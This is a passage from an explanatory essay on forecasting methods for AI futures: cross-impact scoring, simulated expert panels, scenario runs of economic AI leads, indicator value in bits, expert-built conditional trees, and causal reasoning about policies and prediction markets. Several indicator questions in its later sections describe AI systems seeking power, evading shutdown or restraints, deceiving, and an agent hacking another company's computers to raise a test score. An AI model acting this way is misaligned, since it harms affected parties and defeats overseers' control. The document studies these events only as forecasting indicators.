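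The second ending contains most of the loop from growth to incidents to rules, but this loop didn't come from the grid. The nine factors include safeguards and an international agreement, but a list of combinations can't show that a failure of the safeguards may lead to the agreement. The Centre had also dropped public backlash from the core factors because backlash acts mainly through other factors, such as the chance of an agreement. Choosing independent factors helps keep scenarios distinct but tends to remove the intermediate steps in loops. The writers added those steps back by hand, and different writers could have reached the same combination by another route.

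Dates at least make a scenario easy to check. In The Plateau, progress flattens further by late 2026, but OpenAI's agents doubled their completion rate on short research tasks between March and October of that year.

### Scoring how the factors influence one another

Striking out a pair of conditions rules out every scenario that contains both. An analyst who believes that binding rules slow growth might strike out binding rules together with fast growth, even though other conditions could push growth up enough to keep it fast. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, allows for this by adding up the influences on each condition.

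For every state of every factor, experts score how much it helps or hinders each state of the other factors. A scenario is consistent if each factor is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of all the others. Ties count as consistent. Here are invented scores for the loop from growth to incidents to rules:

| If this holds | it adds these scores |
|---|---|
| Fast growth | Frequent incidents +2, rare incidents −2 |
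| Slow growth | Frequent incidents −2, rare incidents +2 |
| Frequent incidents | Binding rules +2, voluntary rules −2 |
| Rare incidents | Binding rules −2, voluntary rules +2 |
| Binding rules | Fast growth −2, slow growth +2 |
| Voluntary rules | Fast growth +2, slow growth −2 |

The combination of fast growth, frequent incidents and binding rules is inconsistent. Fast growth favours frequent incidents (+2) over rare ones (−2), and frequent incidents favour binding rules, so incidents and rules are in the right states. But binding rules favour slow growth (+2) over fast growth (−2), so growth should be slow. The other seven combinations are also inconsistent, because fast growth leads through incidents and rules to slow growth, which leads back to fast growth in the same way.

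Now suppose that competition between companies scores +3 for fast growth and −3 for slow growth, whatever else happens. Under binding rules, fast growth gets −2 + 3 = 1 and slow growth gets 2 − 3 = −1, so growth stays fast. The only consistent combination is now fast growth, frequent incidents and binding rules. This result depends on both of competition's scores. If competition scored +3 for fast growth and 0 for slow growth, slow growth would still win under binding rules by 2 to 1.

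The analyst can recover a sequence of events by starting from any combination and repeatedly moving every factor to its highest-scoring state. Starting from slow growth, rare incidents and voluntary rules gives:

| Step | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Slow, rare, voluntary | Slow, rare, voluntary |
| 1 | Fast, rare, voluntary | Fast, rare, voluntary |
| 2 | Fast, frequent, voluntary | Fast, frequent, voluntary |
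| 3 | Fast, frequent, binding | Fast, frequent, binding |
| 4 | Slow, frequent, binding | No further change |
| 5 | Slow, rare, binding | |
| 6 | Slow, rare, voluntary | |

Without competition, the sequence repeats every six steps. So the lack of a consistent combination means that, on these scores, the factors never settle, not that they can't coexist. Governments tighten the rules after a run of incidents and relax them once the incidents stop, which allows the next run to begin.

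With competition, every starting point leads to the same combination within three steps. In that combination, binding rules exist but fail to slow growth, so incidents stay frequent. This result depends on competition being at least as strong as the effect of the rules. If competition scored only +1 and −1, growth would slow under binding rules and the cycle would return.

The procedure updates all the factors at once, as if a legislature could respond as quickly as a software company, so its steps don't correspond to years. If laws took three years and incidents took months, the order of events might be the same, but the period of fast growth under voluntary rules would be much longer, and more harm might occur during it. An analyst who wants dates has to add such delays separately.

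### A panel of simulated experts

A cross-impact balance with 15 factors and three states each requires experts to give 1,890 scores, one for each of the nine combinations of states in each of 210 ordered pairs of factors. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, do this for Germany's path to net-zero emissions. The model played five experts in areas such as policy, infrastructure and public behaviour. Ross and Ross instructed it to make the experts argue before they agreed on the factors, states and scores.

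The simulated experts also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. A computer then generated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. It varied each score randomly around the agreed value, more widely where confidence was low, and added random shocks. It moved the factors towards their highest-scoring states within each period, much as in the table above. A few factors, including public acceptance, changed between periods according to fixed probabilities instead.

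More pathways reached the net-zero state as 2050 approached, because the scores gave that state more support as policy, renewable energy and the grid developed. The share of pathways in a given state shows what follows from the simulated experts' judgements, not how probable that state is, and different scores would give different shares.

A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and consumers, chose one pathway from the set. Ross and Ross had told this panel to prefer pathways that reached net zero by 2050, so its choice is not evidence that Germany will reach net zero by then. A third panel turned the chosen pathway into numbers, such as carbon prices, for energy models.

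The chosen pathway shows how easily a sequence can be mistaken for an explanation. Policy stays at medium strictness until 2040 and becomes strict in 2045. Policy was one of the factors the computer changed at random, though a reader would naturally look for a reason for the shift. Ross and Ross warn that causal wording in their storyline is an interpretation and doesn't establish that one factor caused another. They also warn that a combination can score as consistent and still make an implausible story. In the small example above, an analyst would still need to explain why companies can grow so fast under binding rules.

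The study is not peer-reviewed and reports no comparison with a human panel. Outsiders can look up the argument behind any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This is rarely possible with a real workshop. But five experts played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people who learned about energy separately. Ross and Ross suggest using several different models as the experts, which would help only to the extent that the models had learned different things. People can also step in at any stage, and correcting the 1,890 scores would be a sensible place to start because everything later depends on them.

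### Running a model many times

When analysts can write the loops as equations, a computer can simulate them over time, but usually nobody knows the right numbers to put in. Scenario discovery deals with this by running the model thousands of times with different numbers, marking the runs that end in the outcome of interest, and searching for a simple rule that separates those runs from the rest.

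A good rule captures most of the runs with the outcome and few of the runs without it. Its coverage is the share of runs with the outcome that satisfy the rule. Its density is the share of runs satisfying the rule that have the outcome. If the rule "growth starts fast" had a coverage of 100 percent but a density of 30 percent, fast growth would be necessary for the outcome in the model but far from sufficient.

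*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar approach to study when one economic bloc's early lead in artificial general intelligence fades and when it grows until a competing bloc can no longer catch up. Its model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, AI adoption and amount of hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations describe the core of the model:

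yearly change in Q = b × U − f × Q

yearly change in U = c × Q − g × U

Q is the gap in quality and U is the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. As the follower imitates and catches up, Q shrinks at rate f and U at rate g. b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and c measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. When f and g are both positive, the lead grows if b × c is greater than f × g and shrinks if it is smaller.

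Suppose both gaps would shrink by about 20 percent a year if left alone, so that f × g is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though an analyst who looked at each gap separately would expect the follower to catch up.

The lead can also grow if f is negative, which means better AI directly helps the leader build better AI. Sytsma treats this as the mark of an intelligence explosion. A shortage of hardware limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it doesn't always keep the follower from falling further behind, because the leader can spend its higher income on more hardware.

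Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and with fast or slow investment. In about 21 percent of the runs, the blocs tended back towards equality. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining 28 percent, the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher than the follower's.

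Self-reinforcing AI quality predicts a hundredfold gap very well. It was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with such a gap, a coverage of 96 percent. Given how Sytsma drew the numbers, it should have been present in about 2,500 runs, so its density is about 78 percent. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 runs without it reached a hundredfold gap. The length of the head start made much less difference to whether the lead lasted. About a fifth of the runs returned towards equality whether the head start was 3 months or 24, though among the runs that didn't, a longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common.

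These shares are not probabilities either, and they are less trustworthy than the rule that separates the runs. Sytsma drew the rate at which the quality gap changes by itself from between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, where AI quality reinforces itself, so most runs contained an intelligence explosion by assumption. If the range had stopped at zero, only about 5 percent of the runs would have reached a hundredfold gap. The upper limit of 0.5 comes from assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

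Recovering a chain of events is easier here than with the other methods because every run already has dates. The analyst picks a typical run from the group of interest and checks what changed first. In Sytsma's runs without an intelligence explosion, a lead often starts to grow because wide use improves the AI and better AI spreads further. The leader then runs short of hardware. Its higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow wider use, and this second loop sustains the lead. In nearly all of the 82 runs, the second loop was driving the gap when it became decisive.

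Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures to restrict the leader's research and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in about 68 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of the runs with one. The second figure is low largely because of how Sytsma defined the package. It subtracts 0.04 from the rate at which AI quality reinforces itself, which can be as high as 0.5, so in most runs the package could not have stopped the explosion. A stronger package might do better, if it were feasible.

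The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and it leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control. The loop in which growth leads to incidents and incidents lead to rules therefore cannot appear in any of the 4,000 runs. Varying a model's parameters tests its assumptions about how strong its causal links are, but doesn't show whether it has left any out.

### Sorting assumptions by whether an event occurs

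All these methods can produce more scenarios than are needed to answer a question about a single event. In *Under what conditions?* (*Futures & Foresight Science*), Ekholm and Schaber (2025) start with the event instead. They map the causes that could lead to it, combine the uncertain assumptions, and sort the combinations by whether the event occurs. They illustrate the approach with three cases, including reaching long-term climate targets.

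The running example, in which the pace of AI progress doubles by 2030, can be sorted the same way using four assumptions: AI systems complete month-long research projects unaided, AI assistance makes human researchers productive enough to double the pace, the supply of computing power keeps growing, and nobody imposes a binding slowdown. Each assumption can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations. If the pace doubles exactly when computing power grows, there is no binding slowdown, and at least one of the two sources of research labour is available, it doubles in three of the 16.

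As in the fault tree, every route needs growing computing power and no slowdown. Of the other 13 combinations, seven are only one requirement short of a doubling. Three lack only growing computing power, three fail only because of a slowdown, and one lacks only the research labour. These near misses are more useful than the three successes for judging how secure a slow future is.

The probability of a doubling would be 3 in 16 only if all the combinations were equally likely. Ekholm and Schaber describe ways to include probabilities and deliberate decisions in the analysis. An analyst could estimate the probability of each combination and add up the probabilities of the three in which the pace doubles. To treat the slowdown as a decision, the analyst would do this twice, once with a slowdown and once without, rather than guessing what governments will choose.

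To recover a pathway, the analyst takes one combination of assumptions under which the event occurs and follows the arrows of the causal map from those assumptions to the event. This works directly if the map has no loops. If the map has a loop, such as the cycle of incidents and rules, the same assumptions may lead to the event in one year and away from it a few years later, so the analyst also has to specify when the event is supposed to occur.

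## Choosing indicators to watch

An indicator is an observable event that would change the probability of a later outcome. People planning for a doubling in the pace of AI progress by 2030 can use indicators to learn earlier whether it is becoming more or less likely. An analyst could turn any node on a causal map into an indicator by adding a date, a threshold and someone to decide the answer. For example, precondition A, that AI systems complete month-long research projects unaided, could become the question "By the end of 2027, will METR report that an AI system has completed, without help, at least half of a set of projects that take a skilled researcher a month?"

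Some nodes make poor indicators because analysts learn the outcome too late. A government could impose a binding slowdown at any time before 2030, so nobody can be sure that precondition C holds until the period ends. Analysts can ask whether a slowdown is in force by the end of 2027, but a "no" would leave open whether a government will impose one before 2030.

Indicators can also come from whole scenarios. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, held a workshop with the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI. The organisers began with four possible states of the world in 2030, worked with experts to list and rank indicators of these scenarios, and wrote forecasting questions about the twenty or so most important indicators. Many of the questions were about how likely a policy response, such as limits on computing power, would be after a "warning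 shot", a smaller incident that alerts people to a larger danger.

### Likely enough and informative

A good indicator has an uncertain outcome, and its possible outcomes would lead to noticeably different forecasts. Value of information combines these two requirements in one number, the expected size of the change in the forecast once the outcome is known.

Let p be the current probability of the outcome and r the probability that the answer to the indicator question is yes. The forecast will become q₁ after a yes and q₀ after a no. Then

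value of information = r × D(q₁, p) + (1 − r) × D(q₀, p)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new forecast q lies from an old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The result is in bits. One bit is what a person learns from seeing how a fair coin has landed.

In the running example, p is about 0.15 and A has a probability of 0.6. If A holds, the outcome's probability rises to about 0.23, and if A fails, it falls to 0.03. D(0.23, 0.15) is about 0.032 and D(0.03, 0.15) is about 0.115, so the value of learning about A is

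0.6 × 0.032 + 0.4 × 0.115 ≈ 0.065 bits

The most that any question could be worth is the entropy of the outcome, which is the value of learning for certain whether the outcome will happen:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.15 the maximum is about 0.61 bits, and the question about A is worth about 11 percent of that. Roughly 70 percent of the question's value comes from a possible "no", although that is the less likely answer. News that AI systems still cannot finish a month of research would change the forecast more than news that they can.

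The next table compares A with two weaker indicators, again with invented numbers:

| Indicator | Chance of yes | Outcome if yes | Outcome if no | Value in bits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems complete month-long projects unaided | 60% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.065 | 11% |
| A leading company hands all its research to AI systems next year | 1% | 0.60 | 0.145 | 0.008 | 1.3% |
| A leading company releases a new model next year | 99% | 0.151 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.1% |

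The second event would quadruple the forecast, but it is so unlikely that watching for it is worth about an eighth as much as watching for A.

A combined question can be worth more than the sum of the values of its parts. With the probabilities from the Bayesian network, A and B are each worth 0.065 bits and C is worth 0.060, for a total of 0.19 bits. The single question "Do A, B and C all hold?" is worth 0.25 bits, or 41 percent of the maximum, because the outcome becomes likely only when all three hold. But this question includes C, so a "yes" would come no earlier than the outcome.

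Working through an indicator can also change the forecast it is supposed to inform. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives the example of an expert who starts at 10 percent, thinks about a related event, and finds that her answers imply 13 percent. She might give the event a 20 percent chance, and put the outcome at 33 percent if it happens and 8 percent if it doesn't. Those numbers imply an overall chance of 13 percent, so she must revise either them or her original forecast. According to the post, such an inconsistency is a sign that the event was worth thinking about. The post's code for the calculation is described as giving results in bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so its results are about 3.3 times too small. Results expressed as a share of the maximum would still be correct if the entropy were calculated in the same base.

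### Asking experts for indicators

From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find good indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network in which each node is an event that makes this outcome more or less likely.

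The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They found the experts through recommendations from their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. The researchers added the superforecasters to include people who thought the chance was lower.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained conditional trees and asked for the expert's current probability of extinction. The expert then spent several minutes suggesting events that could happen by a certain year and would raise that probability a lot. The expert had to consider each event at least 10 percent likely. The expert chose the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", described it in more detail, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. The interviewer added each answer to a diagram on a shared screen and repeated the process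 for two later years. The default years were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but the interviewers let experts choose their own after finding that these were too late for those who expected rapid progress.

Experts tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events, despite the 10 percent rule. The researchers suspect that their technique encouraged this. They also regret asking only how much each event would matter, and not how likely it was. To encourage useful answers, they had offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

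A team of question writers turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions, adjusting thresholds where an event would otherwise have been almost certain or almost impossible. For example, one expert described a warning shot in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist might, and the response is inadequate. The finished question, "administrative disempowerment", is whether at least one of five things will happen by 2030. In one, AI systems keep at least 1 percent of a country's population from a significant part of their money for a year. In another, they prevent at least 5 percent of adults from voting in a democracy's national election.

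The finished question is precise, but it leaves out the inadequate response. It could also count events that have little to do with the expert's worry. McCaslin and colleagues mention for comparison that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over suspected financial crime. If AI had made those decisions and the accounts had stayed frozen for a year, the question might have resolved "yes". Analysts should look for such cases before relying on an indicator they have written, because a "yes" from one of them should change the forecast much less than a "yes" from the kind of event the expert worried about.

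### How the questions scored

Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by five colleagues who stood in for concerned experts, to choose questions for closer study. They also added two random questions from the lower half as a check. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question, and finally rated 13 from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts also took part, but each rated only a few questions.

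The researchers compared scores as a share of the maximum possible score. This matters because the maximum depends on how uncertain a person is to begin with. The forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent on average, which has an entropy of about 0.025 bits. The experts put it at about 17 percent, which has an entropy of about 0.65 bits, so an expert has about 26 times as much to learn as a forecaster.

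| Question | Forecasters: chance of yes | Forecasters: share of maximum | Experts: chance of yes | Experts: share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
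| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 54% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and will be cheap | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.37% | 46% | 14.71% |
| An AI passes a strict Turing test by 2030 (a popular platform question) | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |

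By the forecasters' ratings, the interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Those that resolve later were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones.

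The comparison favours the interviews in two ways. First, the 13 questions are mostly the best of the 75, and the people who rated them had helped to select them, so the average unselected question would probably have done worse. Second, the popular questions were not written to be indicators. People forecast whether an AI will make a full-length film because they are curious about it, and nobody on the panel thought that knowing the answer would help much in predicting extinction. The result still shows that popularity is a poor guide to what is worth watching, which is useful to an organisation that has been taking its indicators from a popular forecasting site.

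Even the best question scored only 6.34 percent of the maximum, so it would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Some of the highest averages also come mainly from one person. For administrative disempowerment, one forecaster's score was 25 percent of the maximum, and without it the average would have been about 0.5 percent instead of 3.55. Going by the published averages, the interview questions for 2030 would still have been six or seven times as informative without this one answer, rather than nine times.

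This forecaster gave the event only a 0.5 percent chance, far below the interviewers' 10 percent threshold, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Scenarios that include the event therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's estimated risk (0.5 percent of 10 percent is 0.05 percent). When an outcome is very improbable, an event this unlikely can still be one of the best indicators to watch if it comes before a large share of the ways the outcome could happen.

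The same answer can also move people in opposite directions. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this to mean there would be no general AI at all, whereas the experts presumably pictured a powerful but unaligned system. An organisation that watched this indicator would need to agree beforehand on what a "yes" meant, and a better question would separate the absence of general AI from the presence of an unaligned one.

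Seven of the superforecasters also rated all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions, on mass deaths, administrative disempowerment, power-seeking and pathogens. The probability they gave to extinction would be 10.7 times their starting estimate if all four happened and 0.3 times if none did. That starting estimate had risen to 0.94 percent by then, mainly because one person had moved from 1 to 4.2 percent.

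### Limits of the study

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a larger study might not reproduce some of their results. No two questions differed significantly in either group, so the order of the questions in the table may be largely due to chance. Only four to six experts rated each question. All the experts were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so nobody can tell whether the two groups differed because of their views on the risk, their training or their skill at forecasting.

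There is also little evidence that people can make accurate conditional forecasts or forecasts about events decades away. The forecasters' first answers often broke the chain rule by giving extinction by way of one event a higher probability than extinction overall. The survey software detected these answers and prompted forecasters to correct them, but consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate.

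The researchers did not require the links in the trees to be causal, and didn't ask the experts whether the links were. A high score therefore means that an event is worth watching for, but doesn't necessarily mean that preventing it would reduce the risk. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that a warning shot might even make extinction less likely by prompting leaders to act.

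The work required is another limit, since the study took more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions, or help from language models. *The promise of conditional forecasting* reports a small trial of language models at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the people in a room wrote indicator questions for hard forecasts, such as the share of marriages in 2050 that will be between people of the same sex. The other half rated these questions together with some from a now-obsolete version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. This suggests that a model could produce a first list for experts to improve, but the trial was tiny and its participants had little time, so it doesn't show that a model could replace an hour with an expert.

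### What would move sceptics and the concerned

Indicators can also show whether two sides of an argument are likely to agree later. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks they read, debated, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

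The debate changed participants' estimates little. The median sceptic went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 percent, and many said the project's arguments were not the reason for the change. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The question works well because each answer would be informative to a different side. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. A "no" would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without these capabilities appearing.

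Apart from this, the two groups mostly wanted to watch for different things. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems, while the concerned group's were about alignment and whether research on it was succeeding. Neither group would change its views much in response to progress on many commonly discussed capabilities or AI's near-term effects on the economy. Both would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, but that is a poor indicator for everyone to rely on, because each person would be waiting for the others to react to the evidence.

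The institute used a measure called value of discrimination to find questions that might bring the sides together. It is today's disagreement minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known. By this measure, one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The institute says this is less surprising than it looks, because two people who expected one answer to settle their argument would probably disagree less already.

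The disagreement is partly about timing, which no question that resolves by 2030 could settle. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI, including extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. If sceptics expect the danger to come centuries from now, the absence of serious harm by 2030 is almost no evidence about whether they are right.

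### Following the indicators

The institute put some of its questions to the public in August 2024. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the question about extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and conditional questions that connect each indicator to extinction. Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, has its own versions. Few people have taken part, and their forecasts vary widely. Both sites host the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* In January 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 7.9 percent. In December 2025, a handful of traders on Manifold had it at 34 percent.

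The indicator closest to resolving "yes" is probably the one about shutting down an AI that has sought power. In October 2024, 12 forecasters on Metaculus gave *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* a 70 percent chance. Manifold's question of the same name stood at 66 percent in May 2025. It resolves "yes" only if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $5 million. The system must first have done at least one thing from a list that includes hacking, trying to manipulate people, and getting around its developers' attempts to restrain it.

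These conditions are easier to meet than the name "power-seeking" suggests. Suppose an agent breaks into another company's computers during a test to get a better score, and its developer switches it off for good. That would seem to be enough for a "yes", even though the break-in served only to raise the test score. If the developer instead paused the agent and released a corrected version a month later, people could argue over whether this counted as disabling it. Either way, forecasters who had pictured an AI trying to take control would have reason to change their estimates less than they had planned.

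A question about deception has the same weakness. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, a top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. A single sentence in a company's own safety report could satisfy this, even if the behaviour occurred only in an artificial test. The institute did not post this question, so neither site has a ruling on it. Anyone using it now should first check published safety reports, because an indicator that has already resolved gives no further warning.

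The highest-scoring indicator changed when it went public. The study's version covered the chance that AI would kill over a million people and that the response would then be inadequate. The public version, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024), assumes the deaths have occurred and covers only the response. In December 2024, 22 forecasters there gave a 69 percent chance that the response would be inadequate. The study's figure was lower, at 6 percent, because it also included the chance of the deaths.

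McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the raters again once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their forecasts as much as they said they would. Until then, the scores are untested estimates of how much the raters will learn from the indicators.

### Keeping the questions on a map

A list of indicators soon loses its connection to the reasoning that produced it. Radiant, an application that Metaculus introduced in 2026, keeps them connected. Metaculus' *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes a causal map in which each node can be a forecast, event, policy or trend, and links show how the nodes depend on one another. In the running example, a user could link the question about METR's month-long projects to precondition A and to the forecast of a doubling. When METR published a result, the user could see which other forecasts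 to reconsider.

Radiant also uses AI to help people write questions and find connections they have missed. Users with little forecasting experience can get probabilities from AI forecasting bots, which Metaculus says are nearly as accurate as its community's combined forecast. Filling in a large map therefore takes little effort, but someone who knows the subject should still check it.

The software is still a prototype. Its first users include Renaissance Philanthropy and a group at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Both are using it to map bottlenecks in neglected fields such as bioengineering. Metaculus's consulting clients have used it to study job losses from AI and "military disempowerment", and the Causal Power project uses it for its maps of AI scenarios. Metaculus plans to let several people work on one map, even if they disagree, and to add expected-value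 calculations and scenario simulations.

ARIA also helped pay for Radiant's development, so its use of the software is only weak evidence of demand. Metaculus has not reported a test of whether people choose better indicators or make better decisions with Radiant than with a simple list of questions. Such a test could follow the model of the institute's comparison. Two groups could choose indicators for the same outcome, one with Radiant and one without it, and independent forecasters could then rate the questions without knowing which group chose them.

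## Using a map to judge policies

An official with a causal map usually wants to know what would happen if the government changed one of the map's nodes. Conditional probabilities aren't always enough to predict this, because they give the chance of an outcome when a condition is known to hold, and whatever caused the condition may also affect the outcome. The computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore uses a separate notation for interventions. P(harm | law) is the probability of harm in cases where a law has passed, while P(harm | do(law)) is the probability of harm if someone imposes the law from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have led to it or prevented it.

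In the Bayesian network for the running example, governments are more likely to impose a slowdown if AI systems can complete month-long research projects. An analyst who learns that a slowdown has taken effect should therefore raise the probability of that capability from 60 to about 79 percent. If the analyst instead imposes the slowdown with the do-operator, the probability stays at 60 percent, because a slowdown doesn't make AI systems better at research. To apply the do-operator, the analyst erases the arrows that lead into the slowdown, sets the slowdown to "yes", and leaves everything else unchanged.

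### An audit law that looks harmful

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that makes AI developers submit to safety audits. The law is more likely to pass after near-misses, which are incidents where an AI system almost causes serious damage. All the probabilities are invented:

| | Probability | The law passes | Harm with the law | Harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses occur | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
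| No near-misses occur | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In both rows, harm is less likely with the law. But near-misses occurred in 80 percent of the cases where the law passes and in only 20 percent of the cases where it doesn't, so

P(harm | law) = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

P(harm | no law) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14

A legislator who read only these two forecasts would conclude that audits are dangerous. To find the effect of imposing the law, the analyst erases the arrow from near-misses to the law. Near-misses then keep their probability of 0.5 either way:

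P(harm | do(law)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125

P(harm | do(no law)) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

Imposing the law lowers the probability of harm by more than a third. Near-misses are a confounder because they make both the law and the harm more likely.

This correction depends on the arrows pointing the right way. Suppose instead that the law comes first and leads developers to move risky experiments to contractors whom nobody audits. Near-misses then follow in 80 percent of cases with the law and 20 percent without it. Each combination of law, near-miss and harm is exactly as common as before, but near-misses are now an effect of the law, and imposing it raises the probability of harm from 0.14 to 0.17. Because both maps fit the same statistics, an analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the law or the near-misses came first.

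*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes a case like the first map. The company asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model put the chance at 62 percent if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and at 8 percent if it didn't. It gave the legislation only a 1.5 percent chance, and reasoned that a Congress and president opposed to such a law would pass it only after a severe shock, which would probably bring the damage as well. It didn't predict that the pause itself would cause disasters. The forecast may be sensible, but a senator who took the two numbers as advice would vote the wrong way.

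The same caution applies to events that score well in a conditional tree.

### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

A conditional prediction market lets people bet on an outcome and refunds them unless some other event happens. Tesla's board could compare two such markets on the company's share price, one that counts only if the board dismisses Elon Musk and one that counts only if it keeps him, and choose the option with the higher price. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces this proposal to an article he published in 1999. He calls it futarchy when governments use it.

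The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that these prices are conditional probabilities, so they have the same defect as the audit forecasts. Suppose traders think the company would do slightly better with a chief executive other than Musk, but have heard that the board's chair hates him and might wreck the company to hurt him. Dismissing Musk would suggest that the rumour was true, so the price conditional on dismissal would fall, even though the dismissal itself would help.

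Betting on what the share price will be long after the decision rules out the possibility that a falling price might cause the dismissal, but the chair's hatred would still affect both. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* discusses a 2022 market with the same ambiguity. The market implied an 18 percent chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4 percent if it didn't. Dynomight thinks traders probably did expect a no-fly zone to cause escalation. But they would have quoted similar odds if they had thought that only reckless leaders would declare one, and that they would do other dangerous things too.

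The problem can remain even if the decision-maker promises to follow the prices, as Dynomight shows with an example of two coins. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay, but if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the buyer will get a refund.

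Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up such a market, in which everyone would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before the end. Traders did bid B far above A, but this did no damage because the prices were right by the time the organiser had to choose.

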